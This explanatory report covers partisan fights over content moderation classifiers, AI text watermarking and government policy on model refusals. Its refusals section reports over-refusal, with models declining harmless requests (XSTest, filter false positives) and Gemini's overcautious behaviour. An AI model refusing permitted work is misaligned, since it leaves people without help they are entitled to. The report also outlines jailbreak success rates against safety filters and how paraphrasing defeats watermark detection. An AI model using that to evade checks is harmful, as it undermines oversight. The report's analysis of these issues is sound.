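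Small differences in the threshold affect many people. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of content as hate speech in one quarter of 2021, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a ruling on state laws about moderation. If 1 percent of those removals were mistakes, there would have been more than 250,000 mistaken removals that quarter.

### How one classifier can look biased to both sides

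Suppose two groups of users each publish 10,000 posts. In group A, 4 percent of posts break a rule, and in group B, 1 percent do. In both groups, a classifier catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of other posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 400 | 100 |
| Violations removed | 360 | 90 |
| Innocent posts removed | 96 | 99 |
| All posts removed | 456 | 189 |
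| Share of removals that are mistakes | 21% | 52% |

Group A has 2.4 times as many posts removed as group B and may conclude that the platform is biased against it. Group B can answer that about half of its removals are mistakes, compared with a fifth of group A's. Both groups' figures are correct, even though the classifier is equally accurate for each group.

The platform could try to satisfy group B by making the share of removals that were mistaken the same for both groups. If it still caught 90 percent of violations, it would have to cut group B's wrongful removals from 99 to 24, or 0.24 percent of that group's innocent posts. An innocent post from group A would then be about four times as likely to be removed as one from group B. As long as the groups break the rule at different rates, an imperfect classifier can't equalize both their error rates and their shares of mistaken removals.

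Improving the classifier doesn't close the gap either. Suppose the platform raises its threshold, so that the classifier catches 70 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 0.2 percent of other posts. It then removes about 299 posts from group A and 90 from group B, and the ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.3. A perfect classifier would remove 400 and 100, a ratio of 4. Someone who sees only the totals can't tell whether a wide gap comes from prejudice or from accuracy.

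### Did conservative users break the rules more often?

*Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study in *Nature* that tested this explanation on Twitter. Mosleh and four colleagues randomly sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the election in October 2020, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

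The researchers also looked at the news sites these users had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness. Because many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from a balanced panel of 970 Republicans and Democrats. By the panel's ratings, the median user in the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user in the Biden group, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The Trump group still shared far more of these links when the researchers counted only the Republicans' ratings. The panel also rated some conservative outlets relatively high, including the New York Post and the Daily Mail.

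Neutral enforcement could therefore have produced a large gap in suspensions, but the study doesn't show that Twitter's enforcement was neutral. The researchers didn't know why Twitter suspended any particular account, and linking to a low-quality news site did not by itself break its rules. The study period also included January 2021, when Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the Capitol. Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out bias, and they warn that politically active Twitter users don't represent conservatives or liberals in general.

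In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied individual posts rather than news sites. They used Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful, which makes it hard for one party to control the result.

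Between January 2023 and June 2024, 60 percent of the proposed notes in the study concerned posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that passed the test of agreement, the Republican share rose to 70 percent, or 2.3 times as many posts as for Democrats. The first figure alone could mostly reflect Democrats' eagerness to correct their opponents, but if Democratic note writers had been targeting Republicans unfairly, the requirement for agreement should have reduced the gap. Republicans also did not outnumber Democrats in a random sample of posts. That sample covered all subjects, however, so Republicans may still have posted more about the disputed topics that attract notes.

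Both studies dealt with misinformation rather than threats or hate speech, and neither tested a platform's classifier. Their results make it likely that the two groups behaved differently, as in the worked example, but they can't show that the classifiers were equally accurate for both.

### Whose judgment do the labels contain?

Classifiers can also be biased by wrongly flagging one group's innocent posts more often, which the worked example leaves out. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labeled tweets. The models were up to twice as likely to call tweets offensive if they came from African Americans or were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the labels. Reviewers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when the researchers prompted them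 to think about a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race.

These were research models, so the results don't measure how often Facebook or Twitter made the same mistake. But the results show that a classifier can repeat its reviewers' misreadings on a huge scale, and that complaints of bias could also come from the left, since most African Americans vote Democratic.

Many conservatives object to the rules as well as to errors in applying them. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, researchers asked 3,057 people what kinds of content would lead them to mute, block or unfollow someone. Democrats were more likely to name false, nasty or racist content, while Republicans were more likely to name "woke" content. If a platform prohibits hate speech but not "woke" posts, its rules are closer to Democratic preferences, even if its classifier never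 makes a mistake.

A rule against misinformation can have majority support and still divide the parties. Respondents to a survey in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* chose to remove 58 percent of the posts that denied climate change and 71 percent of those that denied the Holocaust, but on every topic, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts.

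This is also why the balanced panel doesn't fully answer the critics. It addresses the suspicion that liberals decide which sites are unreliable, but not the question of whether platforms should punish people for sharing unreliable news. Someone who thinks adults should judge the news for themselves will object to the punishment whoever supplies the ratings.

### Texas and Florida try to forbid it

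Twitter and Facebook suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. Executives made those decisions, not classifiers, but the suspensions turned moderation into a national grievance for Republicans. Later that year, Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted moderation decisions by both people and software.

The Texas law, H.B. 20, applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It forbids them to remove, demote or label a post because of the viewpoint it expresses. They must also let users appeal removals and report twice a year on everything they remove, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

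This comes close to a ban on classifiers, although it forbids a use of the technology rather than the technology itself. A platform could still filter out spam. The state's solicitor general told the U.S. Supreme Court that a platform could also remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts that supported the group. Platforms could therefore use a classifier to remove posts based on their subject, but not on their attitude to that subject. A classifier has to detect that attitude to remove terrorist propaganda without also removing news about terrorism.

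Florida's law, S.B. 7072, prohibits platforms from removing political candidates and requires them to apply their standards consistently. It also bars them from using algorithms to give a candidate's posts more or less prominence. Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida wrote in *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) that complying with this last provision is "literally impossible" because every post in a feed must appear above or below another.

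Politicians in both states were open about their motive. The Texas law's main sponsor accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives, and Hinkle found it "rather clearly" established that Florida's law was meant to curb the platforms' supposed liberal bias.

Federal judges blocked both laws in 2021. An appeals court let Texas enforce its law from May 11, 2022, but the Supreme Court restored the block 20 days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*. In September 2022, the same appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect moderation because it was not speech.

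The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Moody* in July 2024. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined all the services the laws covered. But it left little doubt that choosing what to show on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage is an editorial decision like a newspaper's, and that a state may not override it to improve the balance of opinions. Three justices appointed by Republican presidents joined Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion. The Cato Institute, the Chamber of Commerce and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, none of them on the left, had filed briefs supporting the platforms. The laws forced conservatives to choose between seeking a better balance of opinions online and letting private companies control their own property.

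The platforms won by arguing that the Constitution protects moderation because it expresses a company's opinions about what is worth publishing. That argument partly supports their critics, since a company that relies on it can hardly claim that its rules are neutral.

The protection may also weaken as platforms leave more of the judgment to software. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the First Amendment protects people who decide to exclude a message and build an algorithm to find it. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and use a large language model to determine what that means, because perhaps no person has then chosen to exclude anything.

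In June 2026, Florida argued before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida that algorithms, not people, decide what users see. Judge Hinkle ruled that the First Amendment still applies when human standards and algorithms both shape a feed, but he added that a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them watching might have to accept more regulation. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that he ruled for neither side and scheduled a trial without a jury for September. Until then, the injunction still protected the platforms from most of the law. Both states tried to impose bans, but the courts have mostly reduced them to legal pressure.

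### From a House report to cancelled grants

On February 6, 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report on moderation tools that the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, had helped fund. The Washington Times (2024) put the total at nearly $40 million. The University of Michigan, for example, had received $750,000 for WiseDex, an AI tool to help platforms enforce their misinformation policies. According to a press article that the committee reposted, researchers in the program had written in emails that conservatives and veterans were especially likely to fall for false information.

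Democrats on the House science committee accused the Republicans of intimidating scientists and pointed out that their own committee, not Judiciary, oversees the foundation (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting*, 2024).

The Republicans had a reasonable concern. The First Amendment would stop the government from deleting most of this speech itself, and the government was paying for tools that would help private companies delete it. But the research grants didn't require anyone to remove posts, and companies could ignore the tools. The report wasn't binding either, but it added political pressure and gave opponents of the research names and sums of money to cite.

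The funding cuts came after Republicans took over the executive branch. Trump signed an executive order against federal involvement in "censorship" on January 20, 2025. In April the foundation announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech, and it began to cancel grants. The House report preceded the cuts, but so did years of other complaints, so it is hard to say how much the report contributed. Platforms could keep their classifiers because they build and run the main ones themselves. The cuts probably did more damage to outside research, including studies that could test whether moderation is biased.

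### Meta loosens its own system

In January 2025, Meta decided to stop searching for minor violations, a withdrawal that was voluntary, at least in form. The company also said its systems would need much more confidence before removing a post. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had been removing millions of items a day and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. In the same announcement, Meta ended its US fact-checking program and said it would replace it with a version of Community Notes.

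Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified ending fact-checking by saying that the fact-checkers had been politically biased. Renault and colleagues argue that their results undercut this reasoning, because Community Notes also flags Republicans more often. But the case for a higher threshold for removing posts doesn't depend on bias. If 10 to 20 percent of removals really were mistakes, a company could sensibly decide that it was removing too much.

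Meta published the first figures on the change in May 2025. It reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of what people viewed on Facebook to 0.07–0.08 percent. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

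This is the tradeoff one would expect from a higher threshold. The increases in harmful content were small in absolute terms, but the rise from 0.065 to 0.09 percent means that people saw violent content nearly 40 percent more often. Meta also measured its own performance, and it had loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time, so some posts that would once have counted as violations no longer did. The figures don't break down mistakes by party, so they can't show whether conservatives had suffered more of them, the complaint that had made moderation a partisan issue.

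### Pressure through trade regulation and visas

Federal agencies under Trump have also discouraged moderation without prohibiting it. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and invited users to report bans and demotions. In June it allowed two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on the condition that they not join with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. This condition affects moderation indirectly, because one of the platforms' main commercial reasons for removing offensive posts has been to keep advertisers who don't want to appear beside them.

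Republicans then turned their attention to foreign governments. The House Judiciary Committee's majority said in *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) that European officials had pressed platforms in more than 100 closed meetings to change their moderation rules worldwide. A company that trains one classifier on one set of rules for every country could end up applying European preferences to American posts.

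The State Department had already begun denying visas to foreigners it accused of censoring Americans. It announced the policy in May 2025, and in December it barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's online safety law. The other four led organizations that campaign against hate speech or disinformation, and none of the five ran a platform.

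Another visa measure applied more directly to the people who build and operate classifiers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the department had told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. Officers were to refuse applicants they found responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. The instruction puts legal pressure on moderation without banning it. Platforms may still moderate as they like, but foreign engineers have a reason to avoid this work.

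## Has watermarking of AI output followed the same path?

Watermarking has not followed the same path so far. Some users resent watermarks, and free speech groups have fought related laws, but in the United States watermarking has supporters in both parties. No government appears to have banned it, and the European Union, California and China require some form of marking.

### Signals and signed records

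AI developers mark their output with watermarks and signed records. A watermark is part of the content, such as a pattern in the pixels of an image or in the words of a text. A signed record is attached to a file and shows where the file came from. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and camera makers and photo-editing software also use it.

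The developer's software makes a signed record by using a secret key to compute a signature from the note and the file's contents. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the note or the picture, the signature no longer matches, so a record is hard to forge. But taking a screenshot or changing the file's format can easily remove the record. OpenAI therefore puts both a C2PA record and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, on the images its models generate.

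Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry a record, so the watermark has to be in the words themselves.

### How to hide a signal in word choices

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that works with almost any model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and then picks one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. The watermark adds two steps before each pick:

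1. A formula uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green list" of favored tokens and a list of all the others. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ.
2. The software adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.

Suppose δ is 2 and two words suit a sentence equally well, but only one is green. The bonus multiplies the green word's odds by e², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50 to 88 percent. If the other word had a probability of 99.9 percent, the green word's probability would rise only from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices that matter little. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) also describes a stricter version that allows only green tokens, which leaves a stronger signal but can rule out the only correct word.

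A detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, g, among the text's T tokens. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance, and the test measures how far the count exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary on the green list, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the text has 130, the z-score is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high if each token were independent of the others, an assumption that repeated phrases make less accurate. In a text of 40 tokens, chance would produce at least the same proportion of green tokens (at least 26 of 40) about 4 percent of the time, so short passages rarely provide enough evidence to identify a watermark.

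### Changing the source of the randomness

The green-list method favors some words, so critics can fairly say that it slightly distorts a model's writing. SynthID's text version, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, belongs to a different family of methods. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces this family to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI.

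In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words give each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random. If the model assigns a word probability p, the software computes r^(1/p) and picks the word with the highest result. Over many contexts, a word with a probability of 60 percent is still picked 60 percent of the time. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, and someone with the key can check for that. When a model chooses between two equally likely words, the chosen word's r averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in unmarked text. When only one word is possible, the average is also 1/2, so there is no signal. This is why factual passages and computer code carry weaker watermarks than essays.

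Google has used SynthID to watermark text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. When Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers, it found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic uses a version of the method and says its own tests also found no effect on quality. Both companies were judging their own products, but Google's test used real traffic, and a large loss of quality would probably have shown up.

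### How reliable is detection?

According to figures published by OpenAI and reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company's watermark detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1 percent, and 17 percent after someone changes a quarter of the words.

If a university checked 1,000 passages of that length, 100 of them from a watermarked OpenAI model, the detector would catch about 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. If students had changed a quarter of the words in the AI passages, it would catch 17 and still wrongly flag about 9 others, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

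In the green-list example, editing damages the watermark so much because each replaced token also changes the list for the next one. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 56 percent still carry the signal. The expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to about 117, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.4. A detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would miss about half of such texts. Methods that use several preceding words lose more of the signal, because each change disturbs several later choices.

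Even a correct match does not prove that Claude composed the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark may appear on text that Claude only translated or proofread. Light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original.

Few people can test text for a watermark. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers, educational organizations and some businesses, but not yet to the general public. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the EU had required marking but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors.

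### Governments make marking compulsory

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but kept the August date for marking, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the marking rule, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*.

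California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies to publicly available AI services with more than a million monthly users. Companies must add a hidden label and offer a visible one as an option (Morgan Lewis, 2026). They must also provide a free detection tool. Large online platforms must start looking for records of origin in January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer a hidden label on new models from 2028.

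China acted earlier, with labeling measures that took effect on September 1, 2025. They require hidden labels in the file data of AI content and visible labels on AI content that could mislead people. They also forbid people to remove or forge the labels.

The United States has no general federal requirement to watermark AI output. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on watermarking but did not require private companies to use it. Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, which removed a source of federal support for watermarking but left companies free to do it.

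Proposals in Congress would go further than Biden did. In June 2026, Democratic senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz and Republican John Curtis introduced the AI Labeling Act (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026). An earlier version in 2023 also had a Republican sponsor, John Kennedy of Louisiana. The *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a conspicuous label and a machine-readable one on AI-generated audio, video and images, and would prohibit products designed mainly to remove them. It is only a bill, and two Republican sponsors don't speak for their party, but the COUNT Act had shown that Republicans were willing to legislate against a safeguard they disliked, whereas these two sponsored bills to require labels.

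### Kohls v. Bonta

The closest thing to a partisan fight over labels began with two 2024 California laws on AI-made election content. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive deepfakes of candidates near an election, and AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing such material.

The challengers included Elon Musk's X, the video platform Rumble, the conservative satire site The Babylon Bee and Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr. Reagan". Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. He rejected AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds, writing that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*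 (2025).

California appealed in September. The free speech group FIRE and the technology policy group TechFreedom backed the challengers in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The *Kohls v. Bonta* case page from HLLI, a legal group that defends the rulings, lists filings up to March 2026 but no decision on the appeal.

The case also raised the problem of compelled speech, in which the government forces someone to express a message. AB 2839 let satirists publish if they added a disclaimer, but in type so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In an earlier ruling, from October 2024, Mendez found that this would drown out the joke.

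These rulings do not clearly threaten hidden watermarks. AB 2839 targeted speech about candidates and elections and penalized speakers, while a general marking law applies to AI output on any subject and puts the duty on the developer. A hidden mark also doesn't disrupt a parody. The conspicuous label in the AI Labeling Act would be more vulnerable, since a parodist could object to it much as Kohls did.

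Watermarking text raises a harder question because the watermark affects which words appear. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) attacks the practice on literary grounds, but a lawyer could make the same complaint as a free speech argument if an American government required watermarking. California avoided the issue by leaving text out. The EU included text in Article 50, but Americans can't use the First Amendment to challenge that in their own courts because it doesn't bind the EU.

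### Could a label discredit honest work?

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, fears that people hostile to AI will use watermarks to accuse anyone who uses it. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, 2026), he argues that a watermark reduces many different uses of AI to a yes-or-no question. A writer who asked a model to tidy a draft could face the same accusation as one who asked it to write the whole thing.

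The worry has some basis. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it. A political campaign could use a watermark match to dismiss an opponent's speech, even if a model had only translated it. Masnick also says that deepfakes have so far caused less trouble than people predicted. If so, watermarking has smaller benefits than its supporters assumed.

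Politicians caught on a genuine recording can also claim that AI made it, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Watermarks can't refute them, because the lack of a mark doesn't prove that a recording is real. A signed record from the camera would be better evidence, if the file still has it.

### Why has there been no comparable backlash?

Invisibility explains part of the difference, although it may only delay complaints. Google watermarked Gemini's text for about two years without much protest. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of the same technique, dozens of users posted on X that they had canceled their subscriptions, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). The technique had hardly changed, but now people knew about it. The Census Bureau had a similar experience when it replaced secret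 swapping with noise that it described publicly.

Anthropic said it had seen no wider trend in cancellations, which suggests that most customers found the drawbacks minor. The complaints were about writing quality, privacy and accusations of cheating, which can trouble people in either party. Nobody has shown that watermarks harm Republicans more than Democrats, whereas a gap in account suspensions made moderation look biased.

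Industry support has also helped, though it is weaker than it looks. About 190 organizations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the EU's code of practice on marking by the end of July. But OpenAI had built prototypes of a text watermark years earlier and had not released them. Willison (2024) describes a survey OpenAI commissioned in which people worldwide favored a detection tool by four to one. Search Engine Journal reported that in another company survey, almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark. OpenAI therefore risked losing customers to competitors that didn't mark their text. The EU's rule reduced that risk by applying to all of them. If governments dropped the requirement, some companies might well drop the watermark.

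The rule's European origin could still cause trouble in the United States. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Masnick finds this hard to believe, and OpenAI's plan to begin with ChatGPT users in the EU suggests at least a rough separation is possible. House Republicans could extend their complaint about European influence on moderation to a European law that changes how an American company's model picks words for American users. California's law has a different weakness, since Trump has issued an executive order that seeks to stop states from regulating AI, as Senator Brian Schatz's office noted when he proposed repealing the order.

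Watermarking may have avoided controversy mainly because very little depends on it yet. The census noise became a partisan issue about seven years after the Bureau announced it, once opponents had linked it to seats in Congress and citizenship. The EU and California rules are four months old, and no politician has lost an audience or an election because of a watermark. That could change after January 2027, when large platforms in California must check content for records of its origin. Watermarking may stay uncontroversial if platforms only display this information, but if they also feed it to the classifiers that decide which posts to demote, it will become part of content moderation, which already divides the parties.

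## How did model refusals become a matter of government policy?

Model refusals became a matter of government policy through federal purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. In early 2026, the Pentagon shut out Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Neither step made it illegal to build or sell a model that refuses requests.

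### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it may continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers add refusals afterwards. They usually start by having people or other models write good answers to thousands of requests, including refusals of dangerous ones. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to answer in the same way.

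Developers then train on preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a refusal scores 2 points more than a helpful answer, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the refusal about 88 percent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers. If raters reward caution too often, the model will learn to refuse requests that only look dangerous.

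Written principles can replace some of the raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues had a model criticize and revise its own answers using a short list of principles, then use the same list to choose the better answer in each pair. Outsiders can read such a list, unlike the habits of hundreds of raters, but the model still has to judge what counts as harmful.

A developer or business customer can also place system instructions ahead of the user's request, which changes the model's behavior without retraining. Röttger and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of the questions outright with its original system instructions and 14 percent without them.

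Finally, a developer can add separate filters, which are classifiers like those platforms use for moderation, to read the request or the answer and stop the exchange if needed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

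Even at such a low rate, needless refusals can far outnumber the dangerous requests blocked, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A filter that stops 95 percent of the dangerous requests and 0.38 percent of the others will block 950 dangerous requests and about 38,000 harmless ones. Loosening the filter would let through more requests of both kinds.

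In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to allow uses that suited the agency's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Danger, politics and contracts

Disputes about refusals often mix up different complaints. People may argue about where a model should draw the line on explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, but few of them want no line at all. When a model declines to write a poem praising a politician, the usual complaint is unequal treatment. The model is biased if it writes such poems only for Democrats, but merely unhelpful if it refuses to write them for every politician.

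A supplier's usage policy differs from a model refusal because it is a promise by the customer. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies, came with a ban on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The ban existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't see what the military asked the model to do.

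Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives three examples of ideological bias, and only one is clearly a refusal. An unnamed model declined to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Another told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A third changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in its pictures.

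That third example matches an episode from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of historical figures who had all been white. Google stopped it from making pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google's attempt to avoid one kind of bias had caused both problems, and it gave conservatives an example that was easy to understand.

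### Do the models lean left?

Most Americans who compare models' answers on political questions think the answers lean left. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) collected about 180,000 judgments from 10,007 people on 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats saw one too, so partisan suspicion can't fully explain the result. People found the answers less slanted when the models were told to be neutral.

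The study measured perceptions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favor one party's position. But a developer can't dismiss the finding for that reason, since many political questions have no factual answer.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its own models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults, including unjustified refusals to discuss politics. OpenAI reported about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

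Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing sides, such as an argument for each party's health policy. Claude graded whether both answers were equally thorough and equally willing to help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides alike in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, two Claude models in 94 and 95 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent.

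When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that refusals on debated topics had fallen from 7 percent to below 2 percent, and that the model refused one side but not the other less than 1 percent of the time. But in Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9 percent of requests. The companies used different prompts, and each chose a test on which its own model did well, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

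The developers' results are compatible with the users' perceptions, because a model can write equally good speeches for both parties and still lean left when asked for its view on gun control. Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the figures are more useful for understanding the complaint behind the 2025 order than for judging the models that agencies buy now.

### From "woke AI" to a contract clause

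The federal rules on political bias in AI apply to purchases, and their wording has changed considerably.

| Measure | Operative words | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Agencies shall "procure only those LLMs" developed under two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Heads of federal agencies |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | New contracts must address "compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles" | Federal agencies, except for national security systems |
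| Draft purchasing clause, March 2026 | An AI system "must not refuse" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies" | Nobody, as a draft |
| Final purchasing clause, October 2026 | Suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective | Suppliers whose contracts include it |

When he signed the order, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order's text is milder, saying that officials should be "hesitant to regulate" how models sold to private customers work. It lets a supplier build in a political judgment if users can readily find out about it, for instance from published system instructions. It doesn't mention refusals of dangerous requests. But it defines neutrality partly by naming one side's ideas, diversity, equity and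 inclusion, as a dogma to avoid. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts this with Biden's AI order, which warned that careless use of AI could cause new kinds of discrimination.

Russell Vought, the budget director whose former think tank had campaigned against census noise, turned the order into instructions. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to obtain each model's usage policy and a summary of its training, risks and test results. Agencies may also ask which outputs a supplier's safety filters restrict, how the model performed on bias tests, and what the supplier changed to comply with foreign regulations. Under these terms, a developer can keep its refusals but may have to explain them. Hickok (2026) objected that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and does too little about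 existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, proposed a much stricter rule in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". One of the license's terms would have banned refusals, with no exception for weapons or other dangerous subjects.

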